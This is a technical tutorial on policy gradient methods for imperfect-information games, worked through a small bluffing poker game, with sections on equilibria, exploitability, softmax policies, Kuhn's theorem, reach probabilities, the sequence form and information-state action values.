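# Policy gradients on game trees with hidden information

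## Game trees, hidden information and policy gradients

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, and a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, determines those probabilities. A policy gradient method improves the policy by repeatedly making the small change to the parameters that would raise the expected payoff fastest. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Researchers also apply it to games such as poker, in which each player sees only part of the position. The usual mathematical description of such a game is a game tree.

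### Game trees and information states

A game tree represents every way a game can be played. Play starts at one node, the root, and each action leads along an edge to a new node. Only one sequence of actions leads to any given node, so game theorists treat the node and the sequence as the same thing and call it a history. At every history that does not end the game, exactly one player acts. Dice rolls and card deals are moves by an extra player, chance, whose probabilities are fixed and known in advance (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*). Each player receives a payoff at a terminal history, where the game ends. In the usual models of reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards can arrive at any time (Koehler, 2026, *Modern Topics in Games and RL*).

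A player who cannot see everything may be unable to tell two histories apart. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game that is a standard toy example, a player holding the Queen does not know whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. The two deals are different histories, and the same bet may win after one and lose after the other, but they look identical to the player. An information state is the set of all histories that the player to act cannot tell apart in this way. Game theorists more often call it an "information set" or "infoset". Kuhn poker has twelve information states, six for each player.

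Definitions of the information state vary slightly. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the set of histories consistent with what the player has observed. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the player's record of observations and actions. The two definitions are equivalent for a player who forgets nothing. Under either definition, every history in an information state must offer the same actions, since different actions would reveal information about the history, and the player must choose each action with the same probability at all of those histories.

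Most of the theory assumes perfect recall, the condition that players forget nothing. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) states it in terms of paths. Under perfect recall, if two histories are in the same information state, the player passed through the same earlier information states, in the same order, and took the same action at each. If these states or actions differed, a player with a good memory could tell the histories apart, so they would not belong in the same information state. Without perfect recall, Farina warns, solving a game can become intractable.

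### A small bluffing game

A very small poker game has all of these parts. Player 1 first decides whether to enter. Leaving ends the game with payoff 0. After entry, chance deals player 1 a High or a Low card, each with probability 1/2. Player 1 looks at the card and either bets or checks. Betting with Low is the bluff. A check ends the game and pays player 1 +1 with High and −1 with Low. After a bet, player 2, who has not seen the card, calls or folds. A fold pays player 1 +1 whatever the card. A call pays player 1 +2 with High and −2 with Low. Player 2 gets the negative of player 1's payoff, so the game is zero-sum, meaning the payoffs add up to zero at every terminal history.

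The part of the game from the deal onwards is an old model. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call it Basic Endgame and cite papers from the 1970s that use it to describe the last round of betting in stud poker. *Sample games*, a list of examples that come with the game theory software Gambit, credits a version to Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook. The entry decision is an addition that gives player 1 two choices in a row, so the first choice affects how often the second comes up.

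Player 1 has three information states: the entry decision, the decision with High and the decision with Low. Each contains a single history, because player 1 sees everything that has happened so far. Player 2 has only one, and it contains two histories, a bet with High and a bet with Low. Perfect recall holds, since player 2 has no earlier actions to forget. Four probabilities are then enough to describe how both players play:

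- e, the probability that player 1 enters
- h, the probability that player 1 bets with High
- b, the probability that player 1 bets with Low
- c, the probability that player 2 calls

(General formulas for game trees also use the letter h, for a history. In formulas for the bluffing game it is always the betting probability.)

The tree has seven terminal histories. The probability of each is the product of the probabilities along its path.

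| Course of play | Probability | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 − e | 0 |
| Enter, High, check | e(1 − h)/2 | +1 |
| Enter, High, bet, fold | eh(1 − c)/2 | +1 |
| Enter, High, bet, call | ehc/2 | +2 |
| Enter, Low, check | e(1 − b)/2 | −1 |
| Enter, Low, bet, fold | eb(1 − c)/2 | +1 |
| Enter, Low, bet, call | ebc/2 | −2 |

Player 1's expected payoff, J1, is the sum of probability times payoff over the seven rows. It is easier to find one card at a time. With High, player 1 is sure of at least 1, and earns 1 more after a bet and a call, so the card is worth 1 + hc. With Low, a check loses 1. A bluff does 2 better than that if player 2 folds and 1 worse if player 2 calls, an average improvement of 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c, so the card is worth −1 + b(2 − 3c). The two cards are equally likely, the +1 and the −1 cancel, and all of it depends on entering:

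J1 = (e/2)[hc + b(2 − 3c)]

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Finding one for the bluffing game takes only a few lines.

With High, a bet earns 1 + c on average and a check earns 1. Betting is never worse, and it is better if player 2 sometimes calls, so h = 1. If player 1 never bluffed with Low, a bet would reveal the High card and player 2 would always fold, but then player 1 should bluff every time. If player 1 always bluffed, player 2 would always call and bluffing would lose money. In equilibrium, player 1 must therefore bluff only some of the time, which makes sense only if bluffing and checking are equally good. The same applies to player 2's choice between calling and folding. Under what Ferguson and Ferguson call the Indifference Principle, each player mixes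 actions in the proportions that make the opponent's options equally good.

Player 1 is indifferent about bluffing when the factor that multiplies b in the payoff formula is zero, so 2 − 3c = 0 and c = 2/3. Collecting the terms in c gives the factor h − 3b, and player 2 is indifferent when it is zero. With h = 1, b = 1/3. Entering then earns 1/3 on average, more than leaving does, so e = 1. The equilibrium is e = 1, h = 1, b = 1/3, c = 2/3, and its value to player 1 is 1/3.

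At these policies, player 2 does equally well by calling or folding. A bet comes from High three times as often as from Low, so a call loses 2 three times out of four and wins 2 the fourth time, for an average of −1. Folding also loses 1. Gambit's *Stripped-down poker* uses the software to solve a near-identical game and gets the same betting and calling probabilities and the same value. In that version, a player who declines to bet a strong card loses the ante, but this doesn't change the solution because player 1 always bets the strong card at equilibrium.

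In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also guarantees its player a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. If player 1 plays e = 1, h = 1, b = 1/3, the terms in c cancel and J1 is 1/3 whatever player 2 does. If player 2 plays c = 2/3, J1 becomes eh/3, which cannot exceed 1/3. With three or more players, the guarantees are less clear, as Srinivasan and colleagues note, and an equilibrium is hard to find.

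Exploitability measures how much best-responding opponents can gain against a policy. Take as a reference point the policies e = 1/2, h = 1, b = 1/2, c = 1/2, for which J1 = (1/4)[1/2 + 1/4] = 3/16. Against c = 1/2, player 1's best response is to enter every time and bet both cards, which earns 1/2, a gain of 5/16. Against player 1's policy, player 2's best response is to call every time, which cuts J1 to 1/8, a gain of 1/16. Srinivasan and colleagues add the gains and call the total NashConv, here 3/8. Rudolph and colleagues halve the total and call the result exploitability, here 3/16, which equals J1 only by coincidence. Both measures are zero exactly at an equilibrium, but published figures can differ by a factor of two because of the definition alone.

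### Stepping uphill on expected payoff

A policy gradient method does not solve for the equilibrium in this way. It starts from some policy and asks only which direction is uphill. Write θ for the list of parameters and J(θ) for the expected payoff of the policy that they produce. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the list of slopes of J, one for each parameter, and the basic update is

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where α, the step size, is a small positive number. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes the family in these terms, as methods that follow the gradient of the map from parameters to value.

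With the other three probabilities fixed at the reference point, the payoff is J1 = 1/8 + b/8, a straight line with slope 1/8. A step with α = 1 moves b from 1/2 to 5/8 and raises J1 from 3/16 to 13/64. It also moves b further from its equilibrium value of 1/3, because a player 2 who calls only half the time folds too often, and bluffing more is the right reply. The gradient gives the direction of improvement only against the opponent's present policy. Rudolph and colleagues point out more generally that expected return can be optimised directly only for a particular opponent or a particular distribution of opponents. When player 2 learns as well, each step player 2 takes changes the slope for player 1.

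There is a practical snag in using the probabilities themselves as parameters. The slope of J1 in h at the reference point is also 1/8, and h is already 1. The same step would take it to 9/8, which is not a probability. One remedy is to project the result back to the nearest valid probabilities after each step. Another is to choose parameters that cannot produce an invalid policy, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as the motive for the softmax. Each action a at each information state s gets a number θ(s,a), its logit, which may take any value, and the policy is

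π(a | s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ exp θ(s,a′)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available at s. Raising the logit of one action makes that action more likely and the others less likely, and the probabilities always add up to 1.

In a softmax policy, a small increase in an action's logit raises its probability p at the rate p(1 − p), by the derivative in *A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning* (2021). For the bluff at b = 1/2, this rate is 1/4, so the slope of J1 in the logit for betting is 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. The rate is close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1, so the policy is slow to change the probability of an action it has nearly ruled out. Finite logits never give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so h = 1 at the reference point is a limiting case.

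With four probabilities, J1 is short enough to write out in full and differentiate by hand. The benchmark games of Rudolph and colleagues have millions of information states, so the slope has to be computed from quantities defined at individual information states. This is difficult because players choose at information states, while payoffs depend on histories. Player 2 sets a single calling probability, c, that applies at two histories, one for each card. If the card is High, calling instead of folding turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 2. If the card is Low, it turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 2. Whether a higher c raises player 2's expected payoff depends on how often a bet comes with each card. That depends on the deal and on player 1's choices of h and b, none of which player 2 controls.

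## Why a policy is a set of conditional probabilities

The numbers e, h, b and c are all conditional probabilities. For instance, b is the probability of a bet given that player 1 has entered and holds Low. Game theory also has an older and apparently more general way to describe random play, as a lottery over complete plans for the game. Policy gradient methods use conditional probabilities instead, and Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this does not limit what players with perfect recall can achieve.

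### Plans, lotteries and conditional policies

A pure strategy fixes one action at every information state. In the bluffing game, player 1 has three information states with two actions at each, so player 1 has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies. One is "enter, bet with High, check with Low". Another is "leave, bet with High, check with Low", which includes actions for cards that player 1 will never receive.

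A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one pure strategy before the game starts and follows it to the end. Player 1 has eight pure strategies, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so a mixed strategy for Player 1 has seven free parameters.

A conditional policy has a separate probability distribution over actions at each information state, and the player randomises independently at every decision. Game theorists call it a behavioural strategy. For player 1 it consists of e, h and b, three free numbers instead of seven. The difference grows very quickly with the size of the game.

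| Information states, two actions at each | Pure strategies | Free numbers in a mixed strategy | Free numbers in a conditional policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (player 1 in the bluffing game) | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 (either player in Kuhn poker) | 64 | 63 | 6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

Some of these pure strategies are redundant. The "reduced" plans in Farina's lecture notes leave out actions at information states that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Player 1 then has five plans, one that leaves and four that enter, and the first player in Kuhn poker has 27 instead of 64. The number still grows exponentially with the size of the tree, which makes a lottery over plans awkward to work with. Even so, Farina notes that optimistic multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm for lotteries, can run exactly in polynomial time on a game tree, although researchers long believed that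 working with so many plans was infeasible.

### What the extra numbers describe

Most of the extra numbers in a lottery have no effect on play. Suppose player 1 always enters, then tosses a coin to choose between "bet with both cards" and "check with both cards". In a second lottery, player 1 tosses the coin to choose between "bet only with High" and "bet only with Low". Under both lotteries, player 1 bets half the time when holding High and half the time when holding Low. The lotteries differ only in how the choice with one card is correlated with the choice with the other. Player 1 holds only one card per game, so this correlation doesn't affect the probability of any outcome.

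Links between two decisions in the same game do matter, and a conditional policy has to reproduce them. Take this lottery, with payoffs against a player 2 who calls half the time:

| Pure strategy | Weight | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter, bet with High, bet with Low | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Enter, bet with High, check with Low | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Leave, bet with High, bet with Low | 1/2 | 0 |

The plans that enter have a total weight of 1/2, and those that enter and bluff have a weight of 1/4, so b = 1/2. Setting b to 3/4, the total weight of all plans that bet with Low, would be wrong because that total includes a plan of weight 1/2 that leaves, so its instruction to bluff never takes effect. The equivalent policy is e = 1/2, h = 1, b = 1/2, which is player 1's part of the reference point. The lottery and the policy both earn 3/16.

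### Kuhn's theorem

By Kuhn's theorem, this conversion always works under perfect recall. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) restates the theorem before extending it to players who do not know of every possible move. In a game with at least two actions at every decision, perfect recall holds if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent conditional policy. "Equivalent" means that, whatever strategies the opponents use, every history has the same probability under the mixed strategy as under the policy. The two therefore produce the same distribution over outcomes and the same expected payoff.

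The proof builds the policy in the same way as the example. Call a plan compatible with a history if the plan's own choices do not rule that history out. Let W(s) be the total weight of the plans compatible with information state s, and W(s,a) the weight of those that also choose action a there. The policy is

π(a | s) = W(s,a) / W(s)

If W(s) is zero, the player never gets to s, and any distribution will do.

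Now follow the path to some terminal history, along which the player acts at s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_L, taking actions a₁ to a_L. Under the policy, the player's own contribution to the probability of this path is the product of the ratios:

W(s₁,a₁)/W(s₁) × W(s₂,a₂)/W(s₂) × … × W(s_L,a_L)/W(s_L)

The plans compatible with s₂ are exactly those that choose a₁ at s₁, so W(s₁,a₁) equals W(s₂) and the two cancel. The same happens at every later step. The first denominator, W(s₁), is 1 because the player has not yet done anything that could rule s₁ out. This leaves only W(s_L,a_L), the total weight of the plans compatible with the terminal history, which is also the player's contribution under the lottery. Opponents and chance choose independently of the player, so they multiply both results by the same factor.

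The proof uses perfect recall to ensure that W(s) is a single number. Compatibility is defined between a plan and a single history, but s may contain many histories. A player with perfect recall has taken the same actions on the way to every history in s, so the same plans are compatible with all of them. Foo and Schipper state this step as a separate lemma. Without perfect recall, the ratio could vary between histories in s, and the player could not act on the variation because those histories look the same.

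A conditional policy can also be translated back into a lottery over plans. Before the game, the player draws an action for every information state and treats the result as a plan. The probability of each plan is the product of the probabilities of its actions. At the reference point, each of four plans has probability 1/4, and two of them enter while two leave. The lottery in the table had only three plans, so several lotteries can correspond to one policy.

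John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. By Kuhn's theorem, every finite game with perfect recall also has one in conditional policies, so a method that searches only among conditional policies still has an equilibrium in its search space.

### Why the policy randomises

Randomising helps only against an opponent who adapts, because some pure strategy is always a best response to an opponent who never changes. None of player 1's eight pure strategies guarantees more than 0, while the equilibrium policy guarantees 1/3. Player 2 also benefits from randomising. If player 2 always folds, player 1 can earn as much as 1, and if player 2 always calls, player 1 can earn 1/2. Against player 2's equilibrium policy, player 1 can earn only 1/3.

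Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in Matching Pennies, a two-action relative of rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each action half the time. Rudolph and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning algorithms cannot represent random play because they learn values and then take the action with the highest one. In rock-paper-scissors, any policy these algorithms could produce is maximally exploitable.

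Randomising also lets a gradient method change the policy in small steps. Player 1's eight pure strategies are the corners of a cube whose three axes are e, h and b, and moving gradually from one corner to another means passing through policies that randomise.

### Why it conditions on the information state

A policy that could depend on the history would often be better, but players can't follow one because they don't see all the cards. Suppose player 2 called every bet made with Low and folded to every bet made with High. With player 1 at the reference point, this would turn player 2's expected loss of 3/16 into an expected gain of 1/8. But player 2 can't see player 1's card, so it can choose only a single number, c, for both cases. This restriction is easy to overlook in a simulation, because the program that runs the game has access to every card.

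A policy can condition on less than the information state, but it then discards useful information. If player 1 bet without looking at the card, h and b would equal the same number x, and the payoff would shrink to J1 = ex(1 − c). Player 2 could then hold player 1 to 0 by always calling. Looking at the card raises the payoff player 1 can guarantee from 0 to 1/3.

### What a gradient method gains

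In a conditional policy, the distribution at each information state must add up to 1, and no constraint connects the distributions at different information states. A separate softmax at each information state is therefore enough to keep the whole policy valid, and changing the logits at one state does not affect the distributions at the others.

In large games, a neural network usually replaces the table of logits. Its input is the player's record of observations and actions, and its output is a probability for each available action. Rudolph and colleagues used a network with three layers of 512 units for every algorithm they compared, on games with 6 million to 27 million information states. Nobody could write down a probability for every pure strategy of such a game. All information states share the network's weights, so their probabilities are less independent than they would be in a table.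 A change that improves the policy at one information state will usually shift the probabilities at others, which helps when similar positions call for similar play and does harm when they do not.

Lotteries are still used in practice. Some methods need an average of all the policies produced during training, and *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) describes programs that store many copies of the network and draw one at random. In large games, this soon requires a lot of computing resources.

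A conditional policy also lets a program sample games with little computation, because the program needs action probabilities only at the information states that come up and can compute them during play. Liu and colleagues give figures for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. One sampled game passes through at most about 4,000 information states. External sampling, an alternative that samples the moves of chance and the opponent but tries every action of the learning player, would have to visit more than 10²⁰⁰ information states in each iteration.

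### The cost of multiplying probabilities

A serious disadvantage of conditional probabilities is that when a player acts more than once on the same path, that player's expected payoff contains products of their own probabilities. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, so if one player makes twenty decisions on a path, the product includes twenty of that player's probabilities. Player 1 must enter before bluffing, so J1 contains the term eb. Without the entry decision, J1 would be linear in player 1's two remaining probabilities.

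These products stop the payoff from being concave. A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. With h = 1 and c = 1/2, player 1's payoff is

J1 = e(1 + b)/4

The payoff is 0 at e = 0, b = 0 and 1/2 at e = 1, b = 1, for an average of 1/4. At the reference point, halfway between them, the payoff is only 3/16. A coin toss between the two plans earns 1/4, but the equivalent conditional policy is e = 1/2, b = 1.

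Concavity matters because any point where a concave function has no uphill direction is a maximum. This is not true of J1. Against a player 2 who always folds, J1 = eb, so the slope is b in the direction of e and e in the direction of b. Both slopes are zero when player 1 never enters and would never bluff (e = b = 0). Entering alone gains nothing because the wins with High and the losses with Low cancel, and planning to bluff alone gains nothing because the chance to bluff never arises. The payoff at this point is 0, although entering and bluffing every time would earn 1. A player 1 who starts close to this point moves away from it, but slowly, because both slopes are small there.

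Farina (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls this a major drawback of conditional policies and works almost entirely with the sequence form instead. The sequence form uses the products themselves as variables, which makes each player's expected payoff linear in that player's own variables.

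## Reach probabilities of edges, histories and information states

The products that make the payoff non-concave are the probabilities of reaching particular points in the game, called reach probabilities. They weight each information state's contribution to the policy gradient, since a decision that rarely comes up has little effect on the expected payoff.

### From an edge to an information state

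Each edge of the game tree represents an action, and its weight is the probability that whoever acts there takes that action. The policy sets the weights at players' decisions, and the rules set them at chance moves. In the bluffing game, the edge for entering has weight e and the edge for each card has weight 1/2. There are two edges for calling, one after each card, and both have weight c.

The reach probability of a history h, written η(h), is the product of the k edge weights on the path from the root:

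η(h) = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_k

The root has reach 1. At the reference point (e = 1/2, h = 1, b = 1/2, c = 1/2), the history "High, bet" has reach 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, the product of the probabilities of entering, being dealt High and betting. The history "Low, bet" has reach 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

The reach probability of an information state is the sum over its histories:

η(s) = Σ η(h), over all h in s

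Player 2 therefore faces a bet with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The sum is a probability only because no single game can pass through two histories in the same information state. Srinivasan and colleagues derive this from perfect recall, because at the second history the player would have a longer record of observations and so be in a different information state. For an arbitrary set of histories, some of which may lead to others, *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) adds up only the earliest ones on each path to avoid double counting.

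(Notation varies between fields. Many game theory papers write π for the reach probability and σ for the policy.)

### Own reach and external reach

For any player i, the reach of a history splits into two factors:

η(h) = η_i(h) × η_−i(h)

Own reach, η_i(h), is the product of the weights on player i's own edges. External reach, η_−i(h), is the product of all other weights, including those of chance. Liu and colleagues split external reach into one factor for the opponent and one for chance. In *DREAM* (2020), the external reach of an information state is the probability that the player would get there by always choosing the actions that lead to it. For player 1 holding Low, this probability is 1/2, because a player 1 who always entered would get the Low card half the time.

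Under perfect recall, own reach is the same for every history in an information state. By definition, these histories share one sequence of player i's past information states and actions, (s₁, a₁), …, (s_m, a_m). The weight of player i's edge at s₁ is π(a₁ | s₁), which depends on the information state and not on the history within it, and the same goes for every later edge. Every history in the information state therefore has own reach

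π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_m | s_m)

We can call this common value η_i(s) and take it outside the sum:

η(s) = Σ η_i(h) η_−i(h) = η_i(s) Σ η_−i(h) = η_i(s) η_−i(s)

The proof fails if a player can forget their own actions. Suppose a player goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, then forgets which way they went. Their next information state contains one history with own reach 0.9 and another with own reach 0.1, so it has no single own reach.

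External reach usually varies within an information state. Player 2 has made no earlier decision at either history with a bet, so Player 2's own reach is 1 at both, but external reach is 1/4 at one and 1/8 at the other.

### What a bet reveals about the card

The posterior probability of a history is its probability given that play has reached the information state. By Bayes' rule, it is the history's share of the total reach:

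Pr(h | s) = η(h) / η(s)

For player 2 facing a bet, this gives (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3 for High and (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3 for Low. If we write both reaches as products, the factor η_i(s) appears above and below the line and cancels:

Pr(h | s) = η_i(s) η_−i(h) / [η_i(s) η_−i(s)] = η_−i(h) / η_−i(s)

*Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) uses the same argument to show that the posterior over an opponent's hidden cards is proportional to external reach.

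In the bluffing game, player 2's own reach is 1, so there is nothing to cancel. Suppose instead that player 2 first had to decide whether to join the game, and joined with probability d. The two full reaches would become d/4 and d/8, and the posterior would still be 2/3 and 1/3 because d cancels. If d were 0, dividing full reaches would give 0/0, but the external reaches would still be 1/4 and 1/8, so player 2 could still compute the same posterior after a bet. If player 1 never bet, the external reach would be zero and Bayes' rule would give no answer.

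The posterior probability of High after a bet depends on the opponent's policy. For general h and b, it is h/(h + b), since e and the 1/2 for the deal are common to both histories and cancel. At equilibrium, where b = 1/3, it rises to 3/4. As player 1 learns to bluff less, a bet becomes stronger evidence of a High card, and calling becomes less attractive even though the rules and player 2's policy have not changed.

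### Why the reaches do not add up to 1

It is easy to assume that the reach probabilities of a player's information states form a distribution. They don't:

| Information state | Own reach | External reach | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, entry decision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1, holding High | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Player 1, holding Low | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Player 2, facing a bet | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

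Player 1's three reaches add up to 3/2, the expected number of decisions player 1 makes in a game. Player 1 makes one decision in half the games and two in the other half. In general, a player's reaches add up to the expected number of decisions, since each information state adds the probability that it comes up. Only the reaches of terminal histories must add up to 1, because every game ends exactly once.

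In some models, the reach probabilities of a player's information states add up to 1 at each step. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2022), for example, a player visits exactly one information state per step, so the total over a game is the number of steps. In the bluffing game, by contrast, the reach probabilities at the second decision add up to only 1/2, because player 1 often leaves.

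Dividing player 1's reaches by 3/2 gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the share of player 1's decisions that fall at each information state. This is an on-policy distribution, which Srinivasan and colleagues identify as the closest counterpart of reach in reinforcement learning, where states may recur and expected visits replace reach. The divisor is 1 + e, so it changes with player 1's probability of entering.

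### The forward pass

A program can compute every reach in one sweep down the tree. It starts at the root with a factor of 1 for each player and for chance. At every edge, it copies the factors of the parent history and multiplies the one belonging to whoever acts by the weight of the edge. Part of the result for the bluffing game looks like this:

| History | Player 1 | Chance | Player 2 | Reach |
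|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enter | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Enter, High | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Enter, High, bet | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Enter, Low | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Enter, Low, bet | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Enter, Low, bet, call | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/16 |

Each edge needs only one multiplication, because the program has already computed the reach probability of the history above it. At each history where a player must decide, the program also adds that history's reach probability to a running total for the information state. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes programs that pass reach probabilities down the tree and values back up in the same traversal.

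*DREAM* gives a formula that recovers external reach by dividing full reach by own reach, but it works only where own reach is positive. Keeping the factors separate avoids this division. For example, if player 1 never enters, the information state with the Low card has full reach 0 and own reach 0, and its external reach of 1/2 can be found only from the separate factors.

A full sweep is quick in Leduc poker, a small test game with six cards and, by Schmid's count, 9,487 histories. The version of no-limit Texas hold'em used in computer poker competitions has about 6 × 10¹⁶⁴, far too many to visit. A program can instead sample games, and each sampled game reaches a given information state with exactly that state's reach probability.

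### The sequence form

The sequence form describes a policy by own reach times action probability. For every action a at an information state s of player i, define

x(s,a) = η_i(s) π(a | s)

At the reference point, player 1 has x(enter) = 1/2 and x(leave) = 1/2. With High, x(bet) = 1/2 and x(check) = 0. With Low, x(bet) = x(check) = 1/4. These values do not include the probabilities of chance's or player 2's moves.

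A list of non-negative numbers describes a valid policy if it satisfies a set of linear equations. For player 1, they are:

x(enter) + x(leave) = 1

x(High, bet) + x(High, check) = x(enter)

x(Low, bet) + x(Low, check) = x(enter)

In general, the numbers for the actions at an information state must add up to the number for the player's last action before it, or to 1 if there was none. Perfect recall makes that last action unique. *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces* (Farina, 2021) calls these equations probability-mass conservation. They resemble the equations for water flowing through pipes, except that x(enter) goes in full to each card instead of being split between them, because player 1 needs a complete plan for each card chance might deal.

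Now write y(call) and y(fold) for player 2's numbers. Each terminal history contributes its payoff, times its chance probability, times one number from each player who has acted:

J1 = ½[x(High, check) + x(High, bet) y(fold) + 2x(High, bet) y(call) − x(Low, check) + x(Low, bet) y(fold) − 2x(Low, bet) y(call)]

At the reference point this is 3/16, as before. No term multiplies two of player 1's numbers together, so J1 is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. In matrix notation, it is xᵀAy, where A holds the payoffs weighted by the chance probabilities. In *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel credits Romanovskii's 1961 work and his own 1996 work with showing that a linear programme can then solve a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. The size of the programme grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

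Linearity also removes the flat spot at e = 0, b = 0 against a player 2 who always folds. In sequence form, player 1 can raise x(enter), x(High, bet) and x(Low, bet) together, and the payoff rises at a rate of 1. However, the equations link different information states, so a separate softmax at each one no longer keeps the policy valid.

To play the game, the player has to turn the numbers back into conditional probabilities by dividing x(s,a) by the number for the last action before s. As *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) notes, this gives 0/0 after any action that the player never takes. If player 1 always leaves, the sequence form does not record whether player 1 would have bluffed. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) avoids the problem by restricting the conditional probabilities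 so that every number in the sequence form stays positive.

### Averaging policies

Several learning methods have guarantees only for the average of the policies they produce, so the method of averaging matters. Suppose policy A always enters and always bets with Low, while policy B never enters and would never bet with Low. A player who tosses a coin before the game to choose one of these policies, then follows it throughout, enters half the time. Whenever this player enters, they are following A, so they always bet with Low.

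Averaging the two policies separately at each information state gives a probability of 1/2 for entering, which is correct, and 1/2 for the bet, which is wrong. The average gives B's plan for the Low card the same weight as A's, although B never gets to use it. Schmid calls this a common mistake. In his example, two policies reach a state with probabilities 0.64 and 0.04, so an equal mixture reaches it with probability 0.34, but the state-by-state average gives 0.25.

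The correct method weights each policy by its own reach. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, give the rule for mixing two policies in proportions λ_A and λ_B. In the present notation, with own reach written η_A(s) and η_B(s), it is:

π(a | s) = [λ_A η_A(s) π_A(a | s) + λ_B η_B(s) π_B(a | s)] / [λ_A η_A(s) + λ_B η_B(s)]

For the bet with Low, this is (½ × 1 × 1 + ½ × 0 × 0) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1. The numerator is the average of the two sequence-form numbers, so the rule averages in sequence form and converts back. To average a long run of policies, a program can keep a running total of own reach times action probability for each action and, at the end, divide each total by the sum of the totals at that information state.

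*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) uses conditional policies for fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponents' average strategy. The paper's full-width version is equivalent to fictitious play with lotteries over complete plans and has the same convergence guarantees, but its time and memory use grows linearly instead of exponentially.

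Sampling can do the weighting without an explicit reach calculation. If a program plays 1,000 games with A and 1,000 with B, A will hold Low in about 500 of them and bet every time, while B will supply no decisions with Low. A network trained to imitate the recorded actions will therefore correctly bet with Low. This works if both policies face the same opponents, because external reach then scales the counts for both equally. Heinrich and Silver trained their average policy this way, using a memory that kept a random sample of actions from the whole run. When they replaced it with a window of recent actions, which drops the older policies from the average, learning in Leduc poker diverged.

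## The value of an action at an information state

Reach probabilities measure how often a decision comes up. A player also needs to know how much each action is worth at that decision. Player 2, who faces a bet without seeing the card, needs a single value for calling and another for folding, although the payoff of a call depends on the card.

### From histories to information states

The value of an action at a history, q(h,a), is the player's expected payoff if the player takes action a at history h and everyone then follows their policies. For player 2, after "High, bet", a call is worth −2 and a fold is worth −1. After "Low, bet", a call is worth +2 and a fold is worth −1.

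A program can compute these values by working back from the terminal histories. At each earlier history, it averages the values of the next histories, weighted by the probabilities of the actions that lead to them. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that a history therefore has a value even if nobody knows the policies that came before it.

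These values would tell player 2 to call with one card and fold with the other, which player 2 cannot do. The value at an information state averages them, using the posterior probability of each history:

q(s,a) = Σ Pr(h | s) q(h,a), over all h in s

At the reference point, a bet comes from High with probability 2/3 and from Low with probability 1/3. A call is worth 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 2 = −2/3 and a fold is worth −1, so calling is better by 1/3.

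Each of player 1's information states contains only one history, so there is no need to average over histories. With Low, a bet is worth 1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × 1 = −1/2 and a check is worth −1.

The value q(s,a) is also the average payoff over all games in which the player reaches s and takes a. This holds only because the player takes a with the same probability at every history in s, so the action gives no information about which history occurred. If player 2 could see the card and called only when it was Low, every call would win 2, so the average payoff of a call would be +2 instead of −2/3.

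### Derivation from reach probabilities

Srinivasan and colleagues express q(s,a) in terms of reach probabilities. Let ha be the history that follows when player i takes action a at h, and let u(z) be player i's payoff at terminal history z. Write η(ha, z) for the probability of getting from ha to z, which is the product of the edge weights between them. Then

q(s,a) = Σ Pr(h | s) η(ha, z) u(z)

where the sum runs over every history h in s and every terminal history z that can follow ha. For a single h, the sum of η(ha, z) u(z) is just q(h,a).

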